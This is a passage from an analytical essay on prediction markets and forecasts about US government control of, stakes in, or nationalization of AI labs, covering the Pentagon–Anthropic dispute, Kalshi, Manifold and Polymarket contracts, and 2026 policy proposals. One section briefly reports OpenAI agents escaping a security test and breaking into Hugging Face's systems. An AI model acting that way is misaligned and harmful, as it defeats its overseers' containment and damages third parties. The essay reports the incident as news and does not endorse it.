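| Between April and July 2025 | 6 | 102 | 34% | 49% | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 13 July 2025 | 7 | 131 | 34% | 48% | 59% | 70% | 77% |
| 15 December 2025 | 7 | 221 | 8% | 42% | 59% | 70% | 77% |
| 19 April 2026 | 7 | 221 | 8% | 42% | 59% | 70% | 77% |

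The fall took at most 90 mana, the total volume of trades between July and December. Manifold gives new users 1,000 mana, so a new user could have caused the fall with less than a tenth of their starting balance. Smaller sums had moved the prices earlier in the year. The price for "by 2028" fell from 54% to 50% on about 2 mana of trades, then rose to 59% on another 29 mana.

The timing is no clearer than it was for DeepSeek. The fall could have come at any point in the five months after 13 July, and four of those months had passed before the Genesis Mission began. The only comment on Manifold came from a trader who bought 5 mana of "yes" and wrote "oh wow 10B is nothing", so at least one of the seven people involved thought the threshold was low.

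The wording of the options is a likelier cause of the fall from 34% to 8% than Genesis. "By 2026" could mean before the start of 2026 or before its end. If traders took it to mean the start, only 16 days were left when the price stood at 8%, so a large fall was to be expected. The other prices fit this reading fairly well. The implied chance that a project would begin in the year between the first two deadlines, if none had begun before, rose from 21% in July to 37% in December. Traders who had become generally more sceptical would not have raised that figure.

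But the market closes in 2031 and its last option is "by 2030", which suggests that each option runs to the end of its year. On that reading, traders gave a $10 billion project only an 8% chance over the next twelve months, just after the president had launched something he compared to the Manhattan Project. They may have thought that the administration had chosen its project and was unlikely to start a second, larger one so soon. The market's volume on Manifold was unchanged in April 2026, which means nobody had traded for four months, so an option's price could have stayed the same even after its deadline passed.

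The $5 billion announced in July 2026 made Carlini's definition more important. If the agencies doubled their commitments, the mission would reach his $10 billion threshold, and someone would have to decide whether it was a single project. It has one name, one lead department and one computing platform. But its research awards come from more than 15 agencies and look a lot like the scattered grants that Carlini excludes, so a strict reader could reject it even at $10 billion. Carlini also accepts the "equivalent" of a $10 billion investment. A generous reader could count the value of supercomputers that the national laboratories already own, in which case the mission might have qualified on the day it began.

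## February to May 2026: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The frontier labs that joined the Genesis Mission did so by agreement. Three months after Trump launched it, the Pentagon threatened to compel one of them, Anthropic. Forecasters could then bet on a question that specified the company, the law and a deadline four months away.

The dispute was over a $200 million contract under which the military used Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, but Anthropic insisted on keeping both limits.

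On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep its products out of military contracts, and to invoke the Defense Production Act so that the military could use Claude anyway, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Two days later Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). That Friday Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

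The Pentagon relied on two separate laws, and the courts have split. A federal judge in California ruled against it in the summer, but an appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for it on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

### Odds of an order under the DPA

Before the Friday deadline, market odds were 23% for use of the DPA, 16% for a designation and 14% for Anthropic giving in, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic and the Department of War* (2026), which doesn't name the markets. The designation came within days. That doesn't show the odds were bad, since events with a 16% chance should happen about one time in six.

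Two Manifold markets, both with a deadline of 1 July, covered what came next. The larger was *Outcomes of the Anthropic vs. US government feud?* and the smaller was *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* (2026).

| Date of price | Market | Traders | Volume in mana | Odds of DPA use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–27 February | Not named | – | – | 23% |
| 7 March | Smaller | 65 | 5,700 | 13% |
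| 7 March | Larger | 566 | 320,000 | 9% |
| 25 March | Smaller | 68 | 5,800 | 13% |
| Late March | Larger | 579 | 350,000 | 6% |
| 19 April | Larger | 588 | 360,000 | 7% |

The late-March figure comes from a copy of the Manifold page saved on 17 June. The odds shown must be much older than that, because the page still lists an injunction against the designation as undecided, and a judge had granted one by 19 April.

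The larger market's prices deserve more weight because it had more than 50 times the volume. Its wording was also looser, so it should have had the higher price, but it had the lower one. "The Pentagon invokes the Defense Production Act" could resolve "yes" as soon as officials invoked the law, while the smaller market's "Defense Production Act used to compel Anthropic" seems to require that the company be forced to do something. The smaller market also hardly traded. Its price was still 13% on 25 March, according to Manifold, when the approaching deadline alone should have lowered it to about 11%.

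The smaller market's only rules for its DPA option were the title and the deadline. Traders could not tell whether an order would count if a court blocked it before Anthropic had to obey, or whether a compulsory survey like Biden's would be enough. This probably didn't matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), published after the September ruling, mentions no DPA order in its account of the dispute, so the option should have resolved "no".

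The larger market had a different problem, because its option didn't name Anthropic. Trump invoked the DPA for munitions makers in June, before the market's deadline. A strictly literal reader could have argued that the option should resolve to "yes", although the market's title limits it to the feud with Anthropic, and the president, not the Pentagon, invoked the act.

The doubt about an order was partly legal. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in Lawfare that whether the act allowed an order depended on what the government was demanding, and that ambiguities in the statute helped both sides. The Pentagon might have used the act only to change the terms of the contract, so that the military could use the existing Claude for anything lawful, or it might have ordered Anthropic to train a new version without safeguards.

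The second demand would have been much harder to defend. Charlie Bullock, who has written about using the DPA on AI developers, said in remarks quoted by thezvi that a company may reject a priority order for something it does not supply. A Claude without safeguards arguably fits that exception. The government could have tried its rarely used power to allocate production directly, but Bullock doubted that that power clearly covered the demand either.

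### Why the designation could make an order less likely

A designation shuts a company out of military supply, while a DPA order would have forced Anthropic to keep supplying. Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treats Anthropic as a security risk and the other treats Claude as essential to national security. Dean Ball, who had worked in the Trump administration, called them mutually exclusive. If the Pentagon had used both, its lawyers would have had to argue both positions in court, before different judges.

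Alongside the designation, the Pentagon sought replacements for Claude and planned to phase it out over six months. On 7 March, traders in the larger Manifold market gave a 95% chance that the Pentagon would sign a deal to use OpenAI's models instead. Having another supplier would give it less reason to force Anthropic to keep providing Claude.

But officials could have carried out both threats. If the replacements had not been ready after six months, they could have kept Claude out of new contracts and still ordered Anthropic to maintain the systems that depended on it. A government that needs a model but distrusts the company behind it also has a reason to take control of the model. The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might design Claude to block tasks the department considered necessary,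 ETV Bharat reported. The designation therefore probably made an order to supply Claude less likely, but it's less clear that it made a takeover less likely.

The market odds are consistent with a designation halving the chance of an order. If traders had expected a 13% chance of an order after a designation and a 25% chance without one, a 16% chance of a designation would give an overall chance of 23%, the figure from before the deadline. However, the 23% and the 13% may come from different markets, and the Friday deadline passed between them. A defense official had told the Washington Post that Hegseth would ensure the DPA was used if Anthropic had not complied by 5:01 p.m., so traders had reason to lower their odds as soon as that time passed without its use.

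The larger Manifold market had a separate option for the Pentagon using both the DPA and the designation. On 7 March that option stood at 9%, the same as the option for the DPA. The equal odds make sense if the designation had already happened, because any later DPA order would then mean the Pentagon had used both. By late March the odds had fallen to 6% for the DPA and 3% for both, and on 19 April they were 7% and 4%.

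Traders may have come to see the two as alternatives, but they were also unsure whether the designation counted. One user had added an option on whether it was "officially issued", which required a listing in the government's database of excluded contractors or a formal instruction to contractors to stop using Anthropic, not just press releases. The option's price fell from 95% on 7 March to 69% on 19 April. Multiplying 69% by the 7% for the DPA gives about 5%, close to the 4% for both, so doubts about whether the designation was officially issued explain most of the April gap. The same calculation for late March also gives about 5%, two points above the price for both, but such a small difference is weak evidence that traders saw the two as alternatives.

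Yet the Pentagon had confirmed the designation directly. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, reported receiving its letter on 4 March. The rules of another market, Accrue's *Anthropic's “supply chain risk” designation removed by...?*, treat 5 March as the date of the formal designation. The smaller Manifold market had resolved its designation option "yes" after Hegseth's announcement, but moderators reopened it because a social media post might not have legal force. Traders therefore had at least three tests for whether a fairly public act had taken place. A DPA order could have caused the same problem, since officials might announce it days before anyone signed it.

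### Kalshi's contract on "operational control"

Kalshi had a real-money contract on a much broader event. It resolves "yes" if the US government has taken operational control of any private AI company or project before 1 January 2030, according to the price tracker PredictMarketCap (2026). A second tracker, Octagon AI (2026), adds that the contract closes early if this happens, and that Kalshi bars trading by employees of the source agencies and by anyone with material non-public information.

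The sentence doesn't define "operational control". Kalshi usually publishes longer terms for its contracts, which may settle some of the difficulties, but a trader who relied on this summary would have had to guess at several things:

- **The kind of control.** The Cairo Review distinguishes custody of a model, authority over its release, control of access to it and ultimate decision rights. A government could have any one of these without the others.
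- **The size of the company.** The word "any" covers a start-up with five employees as well as OpenAI.
- **The meaning of "project".** If Pentagon staff directed the training of one military model inside a lab, they might control a project without controlling the company.
- **The duration.** Control that lasted for a month before the government returned the company to its owners would seem to count, since the government would still have "taken" it.

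The word "private" excludes a laboratory that the government founded itself, so a state AGI project could succeed without affecting the contract. An equity stake would count only if it came with a say in how the company is run.

A June essay in the Cairo Review said the Trump administration had pushed the issue "from oversight toward operational control", citing the Anthropic dispute among other things. But it concluded that the government was close to the labs as an evaluator and early user, not as an owner or operator. The essay used "operational control" loosely, and someone who read only the first passage might think the prediction-market contract was close to resolving "yes".

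Ball's description of a DPA order is perhaps the best test of the wording. He expected that forcing Anthropic to build a military Claude would put Pentagon personnel inside the company, deeply involved in decisions on safeguards and training, and he called this quasi-nationalization. That arrangement would probably count as operational control of a project, whereas an order that only deleted two clauses from a contract would not, because Anthropic would still run everything.

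The price was 37% on 18 March, according to PredictMarketCap. It was 40% in Octagon AI's copy of 7 June, and had stayed between 34% and 43%. Without a price from before the dispute, these figures don't show whether the Pentagon's threats raised the odds.

The largest movement came in April, when the price fell from 43% to 34% on the 16th and returned to 43% on the 18th. Octagon AI looked for a cause and found none. The appeals court's refusal on 8 April to suspend the designation seems an unlikely cause, because the price fell eight days later and recovered within two days.

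The contract trades so little that its price can move without any news. By June, traders had exchanged only 419 contracts in total. Each pays $1 to one side or the other, so at most $419 had been at stake, and buyers of "yes" had paid less than $200 of that. The price could have fallen nine points and recovered without anyone changing their mind, if one person sold a few contracts to the highest bidder and another then bought a few at the lowest asking price.

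The market price and the estimate from Octagon AI's own model both implied a 40% chance that the government would take control before 2030. Octagon AI's headline verdict misread both figures as predictions that this would happen, although a 40% chance means the event is less likely than not. The model's estimate adds little to the market price because the two are the same.

The long wait may also have kept traders from correcting a wrong price. In June a "no" contract cost 62 cents. A trader who thought the true chance of government control was 30% would expect 70 cents back on average, a gain of 13% over three and a half years, before fees and any interest from Kalshi. That is a poor return for the risk, so the price could have been ten points too high without giving anyone much reason to correct it.

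### One company by 2027, any company by 2030

On 19 April, Manifold showed a 14% chance that the US government would functionally seize control of Anthropic by the end of 2027. The market had four traders and a volume of 150 mana. Its rules, which are much more informative than Kalshi's sentence, define functional control as direct management, operational control, or the power to override the board and executives on core business decisions or on developing or deploying models. A court-ordered receivership counts if it leads to direct federal control.

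The two sets of rules would treat some cases differently.

| Invented case | Kalshi: any company before 2030 | Manifold: Anthropic by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A DPA order deletes two clauses from Anthropic's contract | Probably no | Probably no |
| Officials placed inside Anthropic in 2027 direct the training of a military model | Probably yes, as a "project" | Probably yes |
| Officials gain the power to overrule Anthropic's board on any release in 2027 but never use it | Unclear | Yes |
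| The government runs a failed AI start-up for a month in 2028 | Yes | No |
| The government takes over OpenAI in 2029 | Yes | No |

Apart from the unused power, nearly everything that would satisfy Manifold's rules would also satisfy Kalshi's. Kalshi's price should therefore be higher, and it was, by about 26 points. The question is whether a gap of that size is reasonable.

Kalshi's 40% chance of a seizure by the end of 2029 could be consistent with a 14% chance for Anthropic by the end of 2027. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each had half of Anthropic's chance, or 7%, and the four cases were independent, the chance of at least one seizure by the end of 2027 would be 31%. Reaching 40% would then require only a 13% chance of a first seizure in 2028 or 2029. Smaller companies and single projects would add a little more. If the cases were strongly correlated, as they might be if the government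 acted on national security grounds, the chance by the end of 2027 would be closer to 14%, and more of Kalshi's 40% would have to come from 2028 and 2029.

So the odds can be reconciled, but that is little evidence that either is right. Four people betting play money set one of them, and the other had less than $420 at stake. The similar question listed on a Metaculus page, with a deadline one year earlier, stood at only 20% in November 2025. To reach 40%, the extra year and the news since then would have to double the chance. That is a lot to attribute to a dispute in which the Pentagon chose to ban Anthropic's products instead of commandeering them.

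### How serious traders thought the dispute was

Traders' estimates of Anthropic's future value fell after the designation, then recovered at least partly. The company was worth $380 billion at the time, according to Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). On Ventuals, where people bet on what it would be worth when it went public, the price fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and recovered within a day or two, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported. On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion or more in 2026 fell from 90% to 76% and then rose to 83%. Astral Codex Ten's verdict of "no effect" therefore fits Ventuals better than Polymarket, where only half the loss was recovered.

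There were good reasons to think Anthropic would withstand the dispute. The Pentagon contract was small compared with the $18 billion in revenue that Anthropic expected in 2026, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake*. Hegseth's claim that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic was a greater threat, because Amazon and Microsoft have military contracts and supply much of the computing power Anthropic needed to remain a frontier lab. But the Pentagon's letter was much narrower. By Amodei's account, it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. Astral Codex Ten estimated that Anthropic might lose about 10% of its business, and the dispute had helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store.

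Traders also expected the courts to help Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten cited a 28% chance that the designation would stand, which looks too low now that an appeals court has upheld one version of it. On 9 May, a later Manifold market with nine traders, *Will the DC Circuit rule for Anthropic on the merits in the* (2026), gave Anthropic a 55% chance of winning the Pentagon case by 31 August. The court ruled against Anthropic almost four weeks after that date. The valuation odds could still have been reasonable, because a narrow designation does little damage even if it lasts.

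None of this is good evidence about the chance of a takeover. If the government seized a company and paid nothing, each one-point rise in the chance of seizure would cut the company's value by about 1%, and the 14% fall on Ventuals would match a 14-point rise. But the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, so investors might recover much of their money. A DPA order changing the terms of a $200 million contract would have cost them almost nothing. Officials could gain substantial control over Claude with little effect on Anthropic's valuation.

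The odds of a renewed deal better indicate how long traders expected the dispute to last. Polymarket's *Will Anthropic make a deal with the Pentagon by...?* (2026) required a commercial agreement letting Defense Department employees use Anthropic's models. A court victory without a contract would not count, nor would continued use during the phase-out. On 13 May the price tracker Struct (2026) showed 777 traders and a volume of $115,000 across all its deadlines, far more than Kalshi's contract on operational control had attracted.

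Traders gave a deal by 30 June a 28% chance on 13 May and 25% on 16 May. By 18 May the chance was 23%, according to the tracker Orrery (2026). The shorter time left explains about half of that decline. Orrery also showed that the odds of a deal by 30 April fell about 15 points to 9% in the last full week of April, and that contract resolved "no". So traders thought the dispute would do Anthropic little harm, but most did not expect it to end soon.

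*Anthropic vs USG*, a private forecast posted on the forum LessWrong, used a simulation based on historical cases to estimate a 91% chance that the government would still be blocking Anthropic on 1 May. The company was still on the Pentagon's risk list that day.

The Pentagon could also have made a deal with Anthropic without lifting its ban. Reports in early June suggested that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review. The agency is part of the Defense Department, so a new agreement for that work might have satisfied Polymarket's rules while the designation stayed in force. FutureSearch's *Anthropic 100M defense prime contract by 2027* (2026) found no defense or intelligence contract worth at least $100 million by mid-November, but Polymarket's rules set no minimum, so a much smaller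 agreement would have been enough.

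## June to December 2026: government stakes and calls for state control

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted more control over Claude without owning any of the company. In June 2026 traders turned to betting on whether the government would own part of a lab, with little or no control over it.

### Intel as the model

The precedent was the federal stake in Intel. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, including $5.7 billion from unused Chips Act grants, according to The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026). President Trump had recently called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Trump said he then suggested that Intel give the government a 10% stake and that Tan agreed, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The government got no seat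 on Intel's board.

The Intel deal shows that the government can take a stake in a company within weeks and without a vote in Congress. But Intel was due to receive grants that the government could turn into payment for shares. OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing comparable, so the government would have needed new money or a company willing to give its shares away.

By late October 2026, the Trump administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or warrants (rights to acquire shares later), worth about $30 billion in total, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The Intel stake was then worth roughly $41 billion, more than four times what the government had paid.

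Traders initially thought a similar deal with an AI developer was unlikely. In December 2025, Manifold's *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta* stood at 10%, with seven traders and 205 mana in volume. The market also covers xAI and explicitly counts an Intel-style deal. On Kalshi, a contract on a stake in OpenAI cost 15 cents in April 2026. On 18 May, Polymarket's *Which companies will the US take a stake in?* showed 13% for OpenAI and 18% for Anthropic.

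The odds of the US government taking a stake in Anthropic before 2027 had fallen from 26% to 16% over three days that month, according to Prediction Hunt's *US Equity Stake in Anthropic Drops to 16% Before 2027* (2026). Prediction Hunt, which tracks market prices, found the drop surprising because Anthropic had just agreed to a partnership with the Department of Energy and was letting the government test its models before release. But neither arrangement involves selling shares. If anything, a government that can already test and use a company's models has less need to own part of it.

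### What counts as a stake

Kalshi's contract on OpenAI pays out if the government takes any stake above 0% before 2027. The general terms, in Kalshi's *COMPANYSTAKE*, are broad in several other ways:

- An official announcement that the government is taking a stake is enough, even if the purchase is incomplete at the deadline.
- Warrants, options and convertible debt can count if public reports treat the deal as equivalent to holding equity.
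- Shares held by a sovereign wealth fund count if the government officially confirms its link to the fund.
- The government can sell the shares again before the deadline without changing the result.

An ordinary loan does not count, and neither do leaks or speculation in the press.

Polymarket's rules, reproduced in Accrue's *Which companies will the US take a stake in?*, are similar on convertible rights, loans and government funds, but stricter on announcements. The government has to announce a completed purchase or a binding agreement to complete one, so plans and suggestions do not count.

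This difference could easily decide a bet. In December 2025 the government announced a preliminary agreement to invest $150 million in xLight, which makes lasers for chip production, and it finalized the deal in June 2026. If officials announced a preliminary deal with OpenAI in December 2026 and took as long to finish it, Kalshi's contract could resolve "yes" and Polymarket's "no". Kalshi's result would also be open to dispute, because an announcement is enough under its payout rule, but an example in the same document describes a fund that "announces and completes" its purchase.

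Polymarket also excludes shares held by pension funds and index funds, which Kalshi's terms don't mention. If Anthropic went public, index funds that track the whole stock market would have to buy some of its shares, and federal employees have retirement savings in such funds. Kalshi would probably not count those shares as a government stake, because the savings belong to the employees, but an explicit exclusion would have been sensible with a threshold of 0%.

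### From 5 June to 17 June

Three proposals for public ownership of AI companies were under discussion in early June. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a one-time 50% tax on the large AI companies, paid in shares, which would give the public a half stake in them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was promoting a public wealth fund that would start with a stake in his own company. On 5 June, days after Sanders's proposal, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). He described the idea as "a partnership in this revolution".

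Any of the three would count as a "yes" if it led to an actual transfer of shares. But Sanders's tax needed an act of Congress, which had little chance of passing by the end of 2026, so a transfer before then depended on Trump reaching a deal with a willing company.

The odds that the US would take a stake in OpenAI before 2027 rose from 18% to 64% in three days, according to Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* (2026). The highest price from those days was 68%. The article doesn't name the exchange, but the price probably came from Kalshi, because the question it quotes, "Which companies will the US take a stake in before 2027?", differs from Polymarket's title.

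Prediction Hunt's article dated Trump's remarks to 6 June, a day late, and wrongly said that Kalshi's terms required the government to hold a stake by 31 December. The terms require only an announcement by then, so a trader who relied on the article would have set the odds too low.

A second article, Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% on Bipartisan Push for US Ownership*, describes a rise from 50% to 64%, also in three days. Both articles can be right if their three-day periods began on different dates. In that case, most of the rise, from 18% to 50%, came early, and some of it may have come before Trump spoke. By then, newspapers had reported preliminary talks between senior officials and AI companies about shares or profit-sharing, which would be better evidence of a coming deal than a remark to reporters.

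| Date in 2026 | Kalshi, OpenAI | Polymarket, OpenAI | Polymarket, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 15% | – | – |
| 18 May | – | 13% | 18% |
| Early June, before the jump | 18% (probably Kalshi) | – | – |
| Early June, at the top | 64–68% (probably Kalshi) | – | – |
| 17 June | – | 20% | – |
| 14 July | – | 16% | 20% |

By 17 June Polymarket's price for OpenAI was 20%. The 64% figure from 8 June probably comes from a different exchange, so the gap should not be read as a fall in one market. If 64% was right on 8 June and the daily chance of a deal stayed the same, the approaching deadline would have lowered the price only to about 62% by 17 June.

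Kalshi's looser rule on announcements explains at most part of the gap. If both prices had been correct on the same day, there would have been a 44% chance of officials announcing a stake in OpenAI by year-end without signing anything binding. The administration does announce preliminary deals, but 44% is far too high. More likely, Kalshi traders reacted strongly to the news and the excitement had passed by mid-month.

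Polymarket traders may not have reacted much to Trump's remarks. The contract on OpenAI had a volume of $1,150 on 18 May, and Accrue showed a rounded "$1K" on 14 July, which means less than $2,000 under any rounding. Traders therefore exchanged at most about $850 in the eight weeks that included the remarks. By contrast, a Polymarket contract on the timing of Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) had attracted $6 million by 28 October, according to CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*.

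Another reason to distrust the Polymarket prices is that they gave Anthropic higher odds than OpenAI in July, at 20% and 16%. Accrue's page shows that Anthropic had earlier been 24.5 points higher. But press reports that month revealed that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, a source told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. Traders who knew this should have given OpenAI the higher odds.

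Still, 16% was a much better estimate for OpenAI than 64%. About four months after Trump's June remarks, TIME asked him about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and he answered "I might". In late November he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia, according to Mint (2026), though he had told CNBC that he worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading. Nvidia makes chips and is not a frontier lab, so a stake in it would not resolve the contracts on OpenAI and Anthropic.

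### At least 1% of both companies

Kalshi also listed a contract on whether the government will own at least 1% of both OpenAI and Anthropic before 20 January 2029, the day Trump's term ends. It cost 56 cents in a copy of the page from August 2026.

The August market's deadline was more than two years later, which could explain why its price for both deals was higher than Polymarket's July prices for single deals, 16% for OpenAI and 20% for Anthropic. If the daily chances implied by the July prices had stayed constant until January 2029, the chance of a stake would have been about 61% for OpenAI and 70% for Anthropic. The chance of both would have been 43% if the deals were independent, and up to 61% if a deal with OpenAI always came with one for Anthropic. The August price falls within that range.

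The deals would probably be linked. Altman suggested that other leading AI companies should put about 5% of their shares into a government-run fund, and a fund with several contributors would satisfy the contract all at once. The government is less likely to buy shares, because of the cost. In the autumn OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and reports put Anthropic's likely value at its IPO between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. One percent of both companies would cost $29 billion to $34 billion, about as much as the 43 earlier deals combined.

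The weak point is the assumption that the daily chance stays constant for two and a half years. The chance could rise if the companies came to want the government's goodwill or the public demanded a share of the profits, and it could fall to almost nothing if Trump lost interest. The 56-cent price is weak evidence either way, because it is the only known price and the trading volume is unknown.

### Why a stake is not control

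Commentators quickly described the June proposals as nationalization. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes "hard" nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, from a "soft" kind that includes equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships. This definition of nationalization differs from the one forecasters are betting on.

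An Intel-style stake in OpenAI would fall far short of resolving Young's nationalization market to "yes". That market requires two categories to be met, and government ownership counts as one only above 25% of the voting shares. The stake would not satisfy Kalshi's contract on control either, because a minority shareholder without a board seat does not have "operational control".

The same is true of Manifold's *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies*, which requires direct managerial authority that is dominant but not necessarily complete. An undated copy shows a 22% chance of control before 2030, with seven traders and a volume of 910 mana.

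Sanders's proposal is a closer case. If the government owned exactly half of a company, it would just miss Young's test for hard nationalization, which requires majority ownership and voting rights. The stake would meet the finance category if the shares carried votes. With half the votes, the government could presumably fill at least two board seats, which would also meet the governance category and make the soft bet resolve "yes".

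By contrast, the profit-sharing that officials reportedly discussed would not count as a stake on Kalshi or Polymarket, because the government would own no shares, but it would meet Young's finance category if it were compulsory. A "golden share", like the one the government obtained in U.S. Steel, typically gives its holder a veto over certain decisions and little or no claim on profits. It would also meet the finance category, but it is unclear whether it would amount to more than 0% of a company's equity.

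The June jump in the odds of a government stake, from 18% to 64%, should have had only a small effect on the odds of control. If one stake in twenty eventually led to control, perhaps because a government with money at risk started to interfere, the jump would add about two percentage points to the chance of control. On 7 June, two days after Trump's remarks, Octagon AI recorded a price of 40% for Kalshi's control contract, which was within its range of the previous months. The steady price is consistent with traders understanding the difference between a stake and control, but there was so little trading that the price might not have moved anyway.

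### Proposals to take over a lab

At least one 2026 proposal called for hard nationalization in the full sense. In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (not the senator) published an essay in The Guardian, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They proposed turning the two companies into government agencies if investors abandoned them. The companies' researchers would work in something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and their data centers would run like public utilities.

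Schneier and Sanders's argument depends on the companies failing first. They doubted that the labs could ever make lasting profits, because frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while open-source and Chinese rivals give away models that are nearly as good. They argued that the government should "catch the companies as they fall", which resembles the rescue of General Motors more than the national security takeover that Aschenbrenner expected.

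The essay is useful to forecasters mainly because it splits the estimate into two parts. If there were a 15% chance that OpenAI or Anthropic collapsed before 2030, and a 10% chance that the government then took it over rather than letting creditors sell its assets, this route would add 1.5 percentage points to the probability of hard nationalization. An essay can affect only the second figure, and probably not by much.

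The first figure looked lower in October than in August. Schneier and Sanders were writing after a fall in technology shares, but two months later Anthropic was preparing for one of the largest IPOs in history. Its rising value also made it harder for the government to take over the company while it was healthy. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, just over half of Anthropic would cost more than $750 billion, or about 25 times the total value of the government's equity deals up to then. In 2024, the reply to the argument that a takeover would cost too much was that these two labs were worth far less than Google. That reply was now much weaker.

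### What the break-in at Hugging Face should have changed

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI confirmed in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The incident was quite similar to the frightening hack in Aschenbrenner's scenario. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure like a power grid, but anyone who found the scenario persuasive had good reason to raise their odds of a government takeover.

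It is unknown whether traders did so. No price for Kalshi's control contract is available after 7 June, and the July copy of Polymarket's stake market dates from 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

Later copies of the two Metaculus questions on a government AGI project show no reaction from forecasters. In October 2026, the forecast chance of a government-built first AGI was still about 11%, and the median forecast launch date for a Manhattan-style project was in February 2028, as in late July. Many forecasters seem to have stopped updating their estimates, so this is weak evidence of what well-informed people thought.

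The government's response was a better guide than these numbers, and it did not point to a takeover. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI and technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and security. The accord is voluntary, so it gives officials no power to stop anything. It barely reaches the first of the Cairo Review's stages, visibility, because the auditors would come from outside the government. Trump had also rejected calls to slow AI development, saying China would benefit.

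In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The appointment does not start a programme to build AGI, and it gives the government neither shares in a lab nor authority over one, though the force might count as a state AGI project under a loosely worded forecasting question because of its name. Putting an intelligence official in charge suggests that the White House increasingly sees AI as a matter of national security, which makes all of the events being forecast slightly more likely.

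A "national champions" plan followed in November. A national champion is usually a private company that its government supports with contracts, finance or protection from foreign rivals. Such support can make a company dependent on the government, as the commenter on the 2024 commission's proposal predicted, but it resolves none of the control questions unless the government also gets a say in how the company is run. It could matter more for the stake contracts, because the administration has repeatedly asked for shares in return for support.

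### Amodei's request for a power to block models

On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for a law on frontier AI. Companies would have to assess an advanced model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with access similar to an employee's. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

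Of the 2026 proposals, this one comes closest to soft nationalization as the Cairo Review describes it, because officials could grant or refuse permission. Yet even if Congress passed all of it, it might not satisfy Young's checklist, which requires meeting two categories. Requiring federal approval before a large training run would meet the operations category, but a power to block only the release of a finished model is not clearly on the list. The proposal would meet at most that one category, because its evaluators would be independent rather than the permanent government liaisons that the governance category requires, and the outline includes nothing on finance.

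Manifold's market on whether the government will functionally seize control of Anthropic by the end of 2027 is harder to resolve. A legal power to block a release is arguably both a power to override the executives, which counts as seizing control, and ordinary regulation, which does not. The second reading seems better, because the same law would apply to every frontier lab, and few people would say that the government had seized all of them.

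The answer is easier for Kalshi's contract, because an agency that can refuse to approve a model does not operate the company that made it, just as the Food and Drug Administration does not operate drug companies.

The proposal should not have moved the odds much, because the idea was about six months old. Amodei had already asked in June for governments to have the power to block dangerous systems (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'*). His latest version was received coolly outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Some critics thought it too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI, wanted a ban instead. If such a ban became law and covered the government's own research, a state AGI project would be much less likely.

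### The latest prices

No prices from November or December 2026 are available for any of the main open questions. The table gives the most recent price for each.

| Question | Platform | Latest price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of any AI company or project before 2030 | Kalshi | 40% | 7 June 2026 |
| Control of OpenAI before 2030 | Manifold | 21% | 1 February 2026 |
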